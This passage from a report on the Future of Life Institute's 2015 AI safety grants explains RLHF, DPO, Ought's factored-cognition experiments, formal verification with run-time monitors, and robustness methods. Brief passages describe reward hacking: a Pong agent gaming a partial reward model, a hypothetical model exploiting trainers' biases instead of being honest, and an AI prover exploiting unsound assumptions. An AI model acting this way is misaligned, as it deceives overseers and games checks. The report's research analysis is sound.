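If rA is 2 and rB is 1, this is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. Only the gap between the scores matters, as with chess ratings, so scores of 12 and 11 give the same answer. If the person chooses B, training moves the scores closer together or reverses them. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to 71% and caps every prediction at 95%.

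"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested whether human comparisons of an agent's behaviour could replace the real scores of standard tasks. It hid those scores from the agent, then used the comparisons to teach it some behaviours for which no score existed.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Usually only slightly less effective than error-free simulated feedback |
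| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most games, but failed to finish the first level of Qbert |
| One-legged robot doing backflips | 900 | Repeated backflips, landing upright each time |
| Two-legged robot moving on one leg | 800 | Learned in under an hour |
| Driving level with other cars in a racing game | About 1,300 | Mostly succeeded, but changes of scenery confused it |

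People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience, and the experiments with contractors took 30 minutes to five hours of human time. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 comparisons cost about $36, and the computing cost about $25. In the racing game, human feedback beat a standard algorithm that had the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing a car. However, the results with human feedback came from single runs, and the researchers themselves supplied the feedback for the new behaviours and two of the robotics tasks.

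In one experiment, the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so the rallies went on forever. This happened because the reward model, which predicts the overseer's judgments, had captured only part of the goal. The researchers solved the problem by continuing to ask for comparisons as the agent's behaviour changed.

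### How much the grant had to do with it

The strongest link between the grant and the 2017 paper is the idea that a system can ask a person about a tiny share of its behaviour and predict the person's judgment of the rest. The 2015 scheme chose what to check at random, which was the source of its guarantee, but the 2017 system mostly chose clips on which several reward models disagreed. This was meant to save human effort, but on some tasks it worked worse than choosing at random.

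The grant money is much harder to connect to this work. Christiano and his colleagues worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, and in their acknowledgements they thank both companies for a supportive research environment. They do not mention FLI, although they thank its co-founder Viktoriya Krakovna and its grantee Owain Evans for reading drafts. Other researchers had been using the basic method, learning reward functions from people's comparisons, on simpler tasks since at least 2011. Christiano and his co-authors presented their main contribution as making it work with modern neural networks.

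Under this report's rule, the grant gets no credit for the paper. The grant may have given Christiano time to develop his views on oversight, but he would probably have joined OpenAI and worked on the problem without it.

### From backflips to chatbots

OpenAI applied the method to its language model GPT-3, which could continue a text fluently but often ignored instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the result, InstructGPT. Long Ouyang had led one of FLI's 2015 projects on learning from examples, and Christiano was a co-author of the paper.

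The team hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the team used a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the language model to write answers that the reward model scored highly. This last stage used another 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

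Contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had. The comparison shows that GPT-3 had abilities people couldn't easily use, not that the smaller model knew more.

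The training also passed on the contractors' habits. InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this came from their instructions, which told contractors to reward humility. The contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, and usually just one judged each comparison. Most were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and the researchers said they had matched the model to this group's preferences, not to human values in general.

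*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) then simplified RLHF by removing both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. RLHF normally penalises a language model for drifting too far from its original behaviour, and a number β sets the strength of the penalty. For any reward function, a known formula gives the best possible model under that penalty. The formula multiplies the original probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

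They ran this formula backwards. If a model is the best one for some reward, its probabilities reveal the reward:

reward = β × log(new probability / original probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

The last term is hard to calculate, but it is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the preference formula. Suppose β is 1 and training has doubled the probability of answer A and halved that of answer B. The model implicitly predicts that people prefer A with probability 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80%. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model until these implicit predictions fit the human choices.

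In a test on summaries of forum posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than human-written ones 61% of the time, against 57% for summaries from a model trained with PPO. When human judges compared the two methods directly, they chose DPO's summaries 58% of the time. The study tested models with up to 6 billion parameters, so it did not show which method was better for the largest systems. Stefano Ermon, another FLI grantee, was a co-author, but the acknowledgements list Stanford programmes and the US Office of Naval Research, not FLI.

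*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers the many variants of DPO that existed by then, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still presents the same derivation. Developers have also supplemented human comparisons with other kinds of feedback. Sometimes people write a set of rules and a language model uses them to judge answers. Sometimes a model practises on computer-generated tasks. On 1 December 2026, the American nonprofit Ai2 published *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, which announced a small research agent trained entirely in simulated search environments. These came from software that generates search tasks automatically. People still decide what such systems should reward, but by designing rules and tasks instead of comparing individual answers.

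### Judging work that one person can't follow

None of these methods solved the other problem in Christiano's proposal, which is that a person who can recognise a good backflip may not be able to recognise a sound argument about advanced physics. Christiano suggested a procedure called iterated distillation and amplification. A person answers a hard question by breaking it into pieces and giving them to copies of the current AI system. The person and the copies together should be more capable than one copy, though slower. Developers then train a new system to imitate the group, and repeat the process with that system. At every stage, the group overseeing the training is meant to be more capable than the system being trained.

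This only works if people can divide hard thinking into small, mostly independent pieces, an assumption called factored cognition. FLI gave Evans a grant in 2018 to test it. According to Future of Life Institute's *2018 AGI Safety Grant Program*, the AI systems of the time could not provide direct evidence, so people would stand in for them. Evans worked with Ought, a research nonprofit whose staff included Andreas Stuhlmüller, his co-author on the procrastination research. Ought (2018) described two web applications for these tests, one that organised questions and sub-questions into a tree and another, called Relay, that had fewer rules.

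In the Relay experiment, from September to November 2018, programmers each spent ten minutes on a mathematical puzzle, then passed their notes and code to someone new. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. Ben Goldhaber and Evans reported in *Solving math problems by relay* that 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four in a total of 48 hours of work. One puzzle passed through 41 people, and none of them found the mistake in one line of its code. A participant recalled that reading the earlier notes sometimes took the whole ten minutes. The volunteers were spread thinly and had little practice, so the result is only weak evidence against factored cognition.

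Ought's main experiment tested a more modest idea, that people could check an argument in pieces even if they could not produce it that way. *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used film reviews by Roger Ebert. A staff member who had read the whole review made a true or false claim about it and supported the claim with smaller claims and short quotations. Another added quotations meant to rebut each step. Judges who had not read the review saw one step each and estimated how likely it was to be valid. If they rejected any step, the whole argument failed.

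One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Other parts of the review made it clear that the characters were older (one had graduated from college, for example), but no short quotation could show this, so a judge who saw only quotations could easily miss the error.

Ought analysed 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With one layer of evidence the method classified 65% of claims correctly, and with two layers 69%. These figures are best cases, because the researchers chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data. Under two other rules, accuracy with two layers fell to 59% and 55%, compared with 51% for calling every claim false. Judges often disagreed widely about the same step. The second layer made no clear difference,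 which is the most damaging result for the theory because the plan depends on more layers allowing people to check harder claims.

The study's acknowledgements list FLI's 2018 grant among the support of many donors, so FLI gets part of the credit. Open Philanthropy gave more. Longterm Wiki's *Ought — General Support (2020)* reproduces the text of its $1,593,333 grant, which was seven times the size of FLI's and followed earlier support.

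Ought hoped to test trees with five layers, but turned to building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find and summarise scientific papers. Ought (2023) announced that it had made Elicit a separate company, that most of its staff had moved there, and that it expected its own operations to be minimal for several years. The board members who approved the sale, Evans, Christiano and Owen Cotton-Barratt, had all received FLI grants. Elicit now claims more than 5 million researchers as users (*AI for research & decision-making*). Its commercial success is not evidence that people can oversee an AI system more capable than themselves.

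Others tried the idea on language models. EleutherAI, a research collective, found that GPT-3 could solve some arithmetic tasks only when they were broken into pieces. In *AMA Ought*, staff pointed to DeepMind research that also built answers from small, checkable reasoning steps, though the researchers did not call it factored cognition. These projects showed that dividing a task can make a model more capable, but they did not test whether a weaker judge can catch a stronger model's mistakes.

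Developers now often use another AI system as the judge, and the evidence on how well this works is mixed. In the DPO study, people agreed with GPT-4's choices between summaries 67% of the time and with one another 65% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4 was about as good a judge as another person. With a simpler prompt, however, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, and it chose DPO's summaries 47% of the time, while people chose them 58% of the time. Studies of how well older models judged argument quality also reached conflicting conclusions, and in 2026 researchers still considered it an open question whether AI judges could match experts. A judge may also share the biases of the system it grades if both come from the same model family. Agreement with people can only show that a judge is reliable on work that people are able to assess.

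### Safety method or product improvement?

RLHF's value to safety is disputed, and both sides can cite InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues saw its results as encouraging for alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. The model could follow some instructions in other languages and answer questions about code, although its training contained little of either. RLHF initially made it worse at some standard language tasks, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training material restored most of the lost performance. This mattered because companies might refuse to use a safety method that weakened their models. The researchers also argued that they would learn more from problems found in real products than from theory alone.

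InstructGPT's training improved the product for customers more than a hundredfold increase in size did, and Ouyang and colleagues recommended such training as more cost-effective than building larger models. The training mainly made the model better at following instructions, and did not make it refuse harmful ones. When asked to be polite, InstructGPT produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3, but when asked to be toxic, it produced much more than GPT-3 did.

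In *AI alignment topics*, a note on research he wanted to fund, Christiano asked for work that "advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general". RLHF does not clearly pass this test. Companies had good reason to make their models follow instructions, and several groups were already training language systems on human feedback, so companies would plausibly have soon found a similar method anyway. If so, safety researchers deserve less blame for speeding up the industry and also less credit for making its products better behaved.

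A more serious objection is that RLHF rewards whatever people approve of, including mistakes they fail to notice. An essay on the blog Cold Takes describes a hypothetical powerful model that learns to exploit its trainers' biases and ignorance because this earns more reward than honesty. InstructGPT's excessive hedging is a real but harmless example of a model learning what its raters reward instead of what is useful. People could spot the hedging in its answer about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin only because they already knew what would happen.

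RLHF improved safety by making models more truthful and easier to direct on tasks that people can check, and it also helped turn them into products. Whether it also makes much more capable systems safer depends on solving the oversight problem that Christiano named in 2015. Neither RLHF nor the factored cognition experiments solved it.

Training on human judgments is *in use* and has spread more widely through the industry than any other technical idea from the 2015 round. The programme of factored cognition experiments with people has *ended*. FLI chose the right person and the right problem in 2015, but the evidence links its money only to the factored cognition experiments.

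## Proving that AI systems are correct

Formal verification tries to cover every possible case at once, whereas people who judge an AI system's behaviour, as in RLHF, can only judge the behaviour they see. An engineer writes mathematical descriptions of the system, the environment it works in, and a property it should always have. The engineer then looks for a proof that the system has that property in that environment, or for a counterexample. A small, separate program checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or machine that wrote it.

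A proof that an AI system has a given property is extremely reliable, but it covers only the property and the environment as the engineer described them. A system with a valid proof can still cause a disaster if the property leaves out something important or the description of the environment is wrong. FLI's 2015 call therefore listed verification and validity as separate topics.

FLI gave two grants for formal verification in 2015, to André Platzer at Carnegie Mellon University and Alex Aiken at Stanford. It gave a third grant to Stefano Ermon, also at Stanford, to bring similar guarantees to calculations with probabilities.

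### A car that always leaves room to brake

Platzer worked on cyber-physical systems, such as cars, aircraft and robots, in which software controls physical movement. His proof tool, KeYmaera, had already helped verify ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, but that had taken a lot of work. His grant funded work to make such proofs easier and extend them to systems that use AI.

A simple example from his group is a car driving towards a fixed obstacle. A car with speed v and deceleration B needs a distance of v²/(2B) to stop. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 5 m/s², this is 400/10, or 40 metres. The proof needs the condition that the car is always further from the obstacle than its braking distance, and it shows that no permitted action can make this condition false. Assuming only that the car hasn't hit the obstacle yet isn't enough, since that is also true of a fast car one metre away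 from it.

Braking is always safe in this sense. After one second of braking, the car has travelled 17.5 metres and slowed to 15 m/s. It needs another 22.5 metres to stop, so the total is still 40 metres.

Accelerating is riskier because the car may not be able to brake immediately. Suppose it accelerates from 20 m/s at 2 m/s² and the controller can react only every half second. In that time the car travels 10.25 metres and reaches 21 m/s, from which it needs 44.1 metres to stop. The controller may therefore accelerate only if the obstacle is more than 54.35 metres away. Every permitted action leaves the car enough room to brake, so it is safe after any number of actions, which test driving could not establish.

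The proof can also allow for disturbances. If a downhill slope, for example, could reduce the car's deceleration by up to 1 m/s², the braking distance rises to 50 metres. The proof covers every disturbance within the stated limits, including very unlikely ones, because they may still occur on a long drive.

### From a proof to a run-time monitor

None of this applies directly to a neural network that has learned to drive by trial and error. *Safe AI for CPS* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) explained how to connect the verified model to such a network. An algorithm called ModelPlex converts the model into a formula that a computer can check before each action. In the example above, the formula allows the car to brake if the obstacle is more than 40 metres away and to accelerate if it is more than 54.35 metres away. The network can therefore choose either action at 60 metres, but can only brake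 at 50 metres.

The network can learn any behavior within these limits, and the proof doesn't depend on how it makes its choices. Engineers can use the monitor throughout training or add it afterward. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), early feedback from the monitor also made learning significantly faster.

ModelPlex can produce a second monitor that checks whether the physical system behaves as the model predicts. If a car brakes for one second from 20 m/s and its sensors then show 18 m/s instead of the predicted 15, the road may be icy, and the proof no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer then let the learner take any action, since the list of safe actions depended on a model that turned out to be wrong. They also reward it for getting back to conditions that the model describes well. In their experiments the learner got back quickly, but they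 could not guarantee that it would stay safe in the meantime.

A more cautious version gives the car several models and permits only actions that are safe under every model it has not yet ruled out. Suppose the car can slow down at only 2.5 m/s² on a wet road. Its braking distance from 20 m/s is then 80 metres, so it must keep that much room until its measurements show that the road is dry. The guarantee holds as long as one of the models is accurate. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) went further, with a method that changes the physical model, the control software and the proof together.

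FLI has a good claim to some credit for this work. Fulton and Platzer thank FLI and DARPA for grant money. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Andre Platzer*, reports that the FLI grant supported major contributions to KeYmaera X, the successor to Platzer's earlier tool, including the first public release of its source code. Platzer also used the new tool in an undergraduate course and improved it after watching students struggle with it. But he had started this research long before the grant and would almost certainly have continued without it.

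### A brake that makes the car speed up

Platzer later moved to Karlsruhe, where his group tried the method on a harder problem. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) studied a car in a single lane with other cars ahead and behind. They proved that a car whose controller followed certain rules would never collide with the others, even if its reaction time and braking power varied. They then tested whether neural networks trained in a highway simulator obeyed the rules.

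According to the simulator's written specification, braking always slowed the car, but in the default setup the "brake" action only lowered a target speed. If the car was travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, braking lowered the target to 15 m/s and the car sped up. Even a flawless proof based on the specification might therefore not have applied to this car.

Prebet and colleagues switched to a setting with direct control of the brakes and trained a new network. Their verification tool searched for every situation in which the network would break the rules. After 3.6 hours of computation, it had found 538 crashes in the default environment and 3,593 in a variant labelled "braking". A revised network produced 4,852 and 8,713 crashes respectively. These figures count examples of unsafe behaviour, not how often the networks would crash on an ordinary trip. They show why it's useful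 to check a network instead of trusting its training, though a verifier can only prove a network safe if it is safe.

### Proving the code that trains a network

Aiken's project concerned mistakes in AI software itself. These are hard to find because a learning program with a bug often still works, but less well, and its developers may blame noisy data or a poor choice of model. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Alex Aiken* describes a plan to write programs that update probabilities based on new evidence, along with machine-checked proofs that the programs follow the laws of probability.

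The record lists no publications, but a Stanford paper carried out much of the plan in a different form. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) presented Certigrad, a system for training machine learning models, in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*. They wrote both the program and the proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics.

They illustrate the method with a function called softplus, log(1 + eˣ). Suppose a programmer needs its slope and writes 1/(1 + eˣ), which is wrong. When the programmer tries to prove the code correct, Lean reduces the problem to showing that

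1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

This equation is false for almost every x, and its right-hand side is the correct answer, so the failed proof shows both the bug and the fix. An ordinary test might miss the bug if it only checked x = 0, where both formulas give 0.5. At x = 1, the wrong formula gives 0.27 and the right one gives 0.73.

Certigrad's main theorem is about gradients, which a training program uses to adjust a model's parameters and reduce its errors. Some models make random choices, so the program has to estimate the gradient from random samples. Selsam and colleagues proved that these estimates are unbiased, meaning that they equal the true gradient on average. While working on the proof, they found two mistakes in a short piece of code they had written to speed up the calculation.

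The researchers then used Certigrad to train a small model on images of handwritten digits. The model learned as well as the same model in TensorFlow, Google's standard software, and took only 7% longer for each pass through the data. Developers check a proof once, while building the program, so the check doesn't slow the finished program.

Selsam and colleagues acknowledged that the guarantee has limits. The theorem concerns exact real numbers, while computers round them off. For speed, Certigrad also relied on an unverified outside library for matrix calculations. The proof assumed many basic mathematical facts without deriving them, and a single false assumption, such as that x/x equals 1 even when x is 0, would make it possible to "prove" anything. More importantly for safety, a correct gradient ensures only that training does what the mathematics specifies, not that the trained model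 will behave well.

FLI deserves credit for Certigrad, because it is the only funder the paper acknowledges. The money may not have come from Aiken's grant, since Aiken is not an author of the paper and Percy Liang, who is, had his own, larger FLI grant for *Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness*. But Aiken's grant is the more likely source, because Certigrad is much closer to his proposal than to Liang's. *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision* (2018), about a neural network that learns to solve logic problems, cites an FLI grant with the same final digits.

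Researchers have recently returned to the problem Certigrad tackled. *TorchLean* (2026) lets programmers build, train and verify neural networks in a newer version of Lean, and *Automatic Certified Differentiation in Lean* (2026) deals with calculating gradients. *TorchLean* also warns that a certificate may be valid for the wrong computation, for example if the network an engineer verifies differs slightly from the one a company runs.

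### Probabilities with a guarantee

A self-driving car has to estimate probabilities, such as the chance that a pedestrian will step into the road. Exact methods are too slow for complicated models. Approximate methods are faster, but most don't guarantee any limit on how wrong they might be. Ermon proposed methods that would be fast and certify their accuracy.

One approach counts possibilities without listing them. Suppose a model represents each possible traffic scenario as a string of yes-or-no facts, and we want to count the scenarios in which the pedestrian steps out. We add random rules, each of which eliminates about half of these scenarios. A rule might require, for example, that an even number of certain facts be true. If roughly one scenario is left after ten rules, there were probably about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, originally. Repeating this with new random rules gives an estimate with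 a known margin of error. Rules that involve many facts make the estimate more reliable but the remaining scenarios harder to find.

The Future of Life Institute lists several papers on such methods among the results of the 2015 round, including one on the gap between short and long rules. These papers addressed a weakness of approximate methods. But the certificate covers only the calculation, so a correctly calculated probability is still wrong if the model represents pedestrians' behavior inaccurately.

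Dorsa Sadigh's 2018 grant had "verification" in its title, but the plan made little use of proofs. The Future of Life Institute's *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* (2023) describes a project to learn the preferences of different kinds of people, such as cautious and impatient passengers in a self-driving car, by asking them to compare options. Sadigh would then study how robust the resulting models were. The project is closer to the research on human judgments than to Platzer's work.

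### Why most safety researchers looked elsewhere

Formal verification attracted limited attention in AI safety while deep learning grew, partly because nobody knows how to write down the property that matters most. "Never hit the obstacle" can be written as a short formula, but there is no formula for "harmless" that would cover medical advice, political persuasion and computer code. Even properties that don't involve ethics can be hard to specify. Platzer's monitor needs the distance to the obstacle, and a modern car may rely on a neural network to find obstacles in camera images. Fulton and Platzer acknowledged that specifying what it means for such a network to detect obstacles correctly was an open problem.

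The other reason is size. In 2017, a Stanford team that included David Dill, one of Certigrad's authors, used a tool called Reluplex to verify networks with 300 artificial neurons each, which came from a version of ACAS X for drones. Tools improved quickly, and the 2022 edition of the field's annual competition included VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. GPT-3 was already almost 1,300 times larger than that in 2020. The properties were also modest, typically that small changes to one particular picture would not change its label. (Research on making machine learning fail safely produced guarantees of this kind too.) Proving something about every conversation that a language model might have is far harder.

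Some funders remained interested in verification. Open Philanthropy listed verifying the implementation of machine learning systems among the topics Liang might study with its later grant, and gave $5 million to a US National Science Foundation programme on ways to guarantee the safety of systems that learn. Researchers in robotics and aviation also continued to work on verification, since they could often state exactly what they wanted to prevent.

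### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that formal methods should have a much larger role. They proposed that a safe system should have three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification in that model. The proof might show, for example, that the probability of a certain kind of harm is below a stated limit. Russell, Tegmark and Josh Tenenbaum were coauthors and had all been involved in FLI's grant rounds, but this is no evidence that the grants led to the proposal.

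This is essentially Platzer's method on a much more ambitious scale, and it has the same weaknesses. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argued that proofs apply to symbols and not directly to the physical world. He thought the most worrying threats from AI were too complicated to model accurately, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions in enough detail. A few lines of school physics are enough to predict a car's braking distance, but no comparable theory predicts what a new molecule will do inside a human body, let alone how a society will respond to a text.

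Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to be exact. It can include uncertainty, as Platzer's does when it allows for disturbances, and engineers can begin with narrow tasks in which the physics is well understood. This is a good answer for a power grid or a factory, but it's much less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, because a model that allowed for everything the assistant might cause would probably rule out anything useful it could do.

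The British government's research agency ARIA backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, directed by Dalrymple. The goal was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use models and proofs to check the actions of other AI systems before they took effect. ARIA wanted to show that this could work in areas such as energy. The sum was almost nine times the total FLI awarded to its 37 projects in 2015, even before accounting for the pound's higher value.

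### Proofs written by AI

For decades, the greatest practical obstacle to formal verification was the labour of writing proofs. Platzer justified the effort spent on ACAS X by pointing out that airlines around the world would use it, which is true of few other products. Selsam and colleagues said that verification had substantially increased their workload.

AI systems have now removed much of this obstacle. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to its *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under the direction of one researcher. A month later, Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) that its agents had produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. This theorem lists the basic building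 blocks of a large part of algebra, and mathematicians' original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, did the work in 24 days and found mostly minor errors in the published arguments.

If machines can prove software correct, a company could plausibly afford to verify its operating systems, its encryption software and the code that trains its models. That would be valuable for AI safety even if nobody ever proved anything about a neural network's behaviour. For example, a proof could show that the software confining an AI agent has no bug that the agent could exploit. A small program can check each proof, so people could use proofs written by an AI system they don't trust.

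Reviewers would need to check every assumption in an AI system's proof, as well as the final statement. Certigrad's developers temporarily used some unsound assumptions to save time, and judged that a programmer who wasn't trying to cheat would be very unlikely to exploit them by accident. An AI system trained to finish proofs might well exploit them, because a false assumption often gives the shortest proof.

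Making proofs easier to produce also doesn't solve the hardest part of the problem, which is defining what to prove. Mathematicians agree on exactly what Fermat's Last Theorem means, that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2, but there is no such agreement about what "harmless" means. A better prover also can't correct a simulator in which braking makes the car speed up, or make an unsafe network safe. As proofs get easier to produce, more of the risk will come from bad specifications and inaccurate models, and safety researchers should probably spend more of their time on those.

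Formal verification of AI counts as *revived*. It was a specialist subject for most of the period after 2015, but has since gained a large public programme, prominent supporters and machines that can do the most tedious work. Ermon's part is better classed as *absorbed* into general research on probability calculations. FLI can take some credit for KeYmaera X and Certigrad, but the revival owes much more to progress in AI, which made proofs easier to produce and gave people a stronger reason to want them.

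## Making machine learning fail safely

Five of FLI's 2015 grants, worth about $810,000 together, went to researchers who wanted learning systems to cope with conditions that no engineer had described. Proofs about an AI system don't cover such conditions. Machine learning usually relies on the assumption that a model will receive the same kind of data in use as in training. When a sensor fails or a strange object appears, that assumption no longer holds, and the model typically gives an answer anyway, with no sign that anything is wrong. An attacker can also cause errors by altering the input or the training data.

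Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University called the hardest cases "unknown unknowns". For example, a self-driving car may encounter something its designers never thought to include. A chess program, by contrast, has complete information about its small world, and a weather model can put a probability on rain. Dietterich made unknown unknowns the subject of his presidential address to the main American society of AI researchers, later published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017).

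### Noticing the unfamiliar

A standard image classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object assigns every image to one of them, even when the image shows something else. *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* (Kumar, 2016) describes how Dietterich's team tested conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible labels large enough to contain the right one at a stated rate, such as 95% of the time. The method worked very well when all the test examples belonged to known classes. When the team added new classes, one type of model became very confident that the new examples belonged to the old classes, and more training data made this worse. A neural network trained on ordinary photographs had a similar problem with pictures from the video game NetHack.

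Dietterich's remedy was an anomaly detector, a separate program that scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm above some threshold. His team compared eight detectors, and the best was the isolation forest. It splits the data at random until every example is alone, which tends to take only a few splits for unusual examples. Several detectors needed just 500 to 2,000 examples to learn and, to the team's surprise, got worse with more.

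Setting the threshold is difficult because nobody has labelled examples of every unknown object. In 2018 the team published a solution that uses an unlabelled sample from the real world and an estimate of how many unknown objects it contains. Suppose the sample has 1,000 objects, of which 100 are unknown, and that half of all familiar objects have an anomaly score below 0.3. About 450 of the 900 familiar objects should then score below 0.3. If 451 objects in the sample score below 0.3, roughly one of them is unknown, so an alarm set at 0.3 would catch the other 99 unknown objects.

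Overestimating the number of unknown objects is safe. If the team assumed there were 200, they would expect only 400 familiar objects below 0.3, conclude that the alarm had missed 51 unknown objects, and lower the threshold. With enough data, the method guarantees with high probability that the alarm catches 99% of unknown objects.

The guarantee doesn't limit false alarms. In this example, the alarm would also go off for half of all familiar objects, and a car that pulled over that often would be useless. The sample also has to represent what the system will encounter later, which is hardest to ensure for the rare events that matter most. Even when the alarm is correct, the system still has to choose a response. Dietterich gave the example of a car on an icy road that detects an unidentified object, which is really a blanket of snow. Braking hard might cause a collision with the car behind.

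Dietterich also worked with Dan Hendrycks, whom *(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) lists among his student collaborators. In 2018 they and Mantas Mazeika proposed outlier exposure, which trains a network to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated examples. For instance, a network that distinguishes ten kinds of object learns to give each kind a probability of about 10% when it is shown one of these examples. The hope is that it will be equally unsure about other kinds of object it has never seen. In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich published a benchmark that adds 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and noise, to a standard set of test photographs.

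On his home page, Thomas G. Dietterich lists DARPA, the National Science Foundation, FLI and the Chinese company Huawei as funders of his anomaly detection research. FLI can therefore claim some credit for this work, but Dietterich would very probably have done much of it anyway.

### Admitting ignorance

Brian Ziebart's project, *Towards Safer Inductive Learning*, started from the observation that "I don't know" is often a safe answer. Existing models tended to become more certain in unfamiliar situations, when people would become less certain. Ziebart proposed to train a model against an imaginary opponent who chooses the worst outcomes that still fit the data. Suppose a hospital's records cover only adults. Those records restrict the opponent's choices for another adult but hardly restrict them for a child, so the model's safest prediction for a child is close to 50%. The Future of Life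 Institute lists two papers that applied this approach, one to predicting quantities and one to choosing among several categories. Such a model will sometimes be undecided when a more confident one would be right.

Percy Liang of Stanford also wanted systems to abstain when they might answer wrongly. "What is one to do with an 80 percent reliable system?" he asked in an interview, *Transparent and Interpretable AI* (Marquart, 2018). A person who asks how many painkillers to take is better off with no answer than with a wrong one. Liang's group built a question-answering system that either answers correctly or abstains, according to *AI Researcher Percy Liang* (Kumar, 2016). It considers every way of interpreting language that fits its training examples, and answers only if they all agree. This worked on a standard set of questions about US geography. The guarantee fails if the correct interpretation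 is not among those the system considers, which is much more likely in open conversation than in questions about geography.

A developer may also want to know how often a model is wrong in a new setting before anyone has checked its answers there. Steinhardt and Liang (2016), in *Unsupervised Risk Estimation Using Only Conditional Independence Structure*, showed that this is sometimes possible. They assumed that the input has three parts that give independent evidence about the right answer. Suppose we have three yes-or-no predictors, one for each part, and each is right 90% of the time. Any two will both be right 81% of the time and both be wrong 1% of the time, so they will agree 82% of the time. We can also reason backwards, from 82% agreement to 90% accuracy, without knowing any of the correct answers.

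The arithmetic has a second solution, because predictors that are right only 10% of the time also agree 82% of the time. Steinhardt and Liang pointed out that no method could detect from unlabelled data that the meanings of 0 and 1 had been swapped, so they assumed that the model was still at least roughly aligned with the correct labels. Independence is a more demanding assumption. People write the digit 4 in several ways, for example, and an unusual style could mislead all three predictors at once. Steinhardt and Liang extended the method to handle such subtypes, but an unanticipated cause of shared errors would still make a bad model look accurate. FLI lists this paper and the one on abstaining among the results of the 2015 round.

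### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Liang's best-known result from the grant is a way to find which training examples are responsible for a prediction. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted a statistical technique from the 1970s and 1980s to estimate how a prediction would change if one example were removed from the training data. This avoids retraining the model without each example in turn, which takes far too long if there are thousands of examples.

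The calculation starts with a trained model, whose parameters θ make its average error, or loss, on n training examples as small as possible. It then has three steps:

1. Give one training example, z, slightly more weight. The example pulls the parameters in the direction that reduces its own loss, given by its gradient ∇L(z). The other examples resist, and a matrix H, which describes the curvature of the average loss, measures how strongly. For each unit of extra weight, the parameters move by −H⁻¹∇L(z).
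2. Work out what this movement does to the loss on a test example, by multiplying it by that example's gradient:

influence of z = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

3. Treat removing z as changing its weight by −1/n. The predicted change in the test loss is then −1/n times the influence.

For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts the average of 100 numbers. The average is 3, and one of the numbers is 13. If the loss is half the squared error, H is 1 and the gradient for 13 is 3 − 13, or −10. The formula predicts that removing 13 will change the average by −0.1, to 2.9. The true new average is 287/99, or about 2.899. If the test value is 2, its gradient is 3 − 2, or 1, so the influence of 13 is 10 and the predicted change in loss from removing it is −0.1. The true change is about −0.096, so including 13 made this prediction worse.

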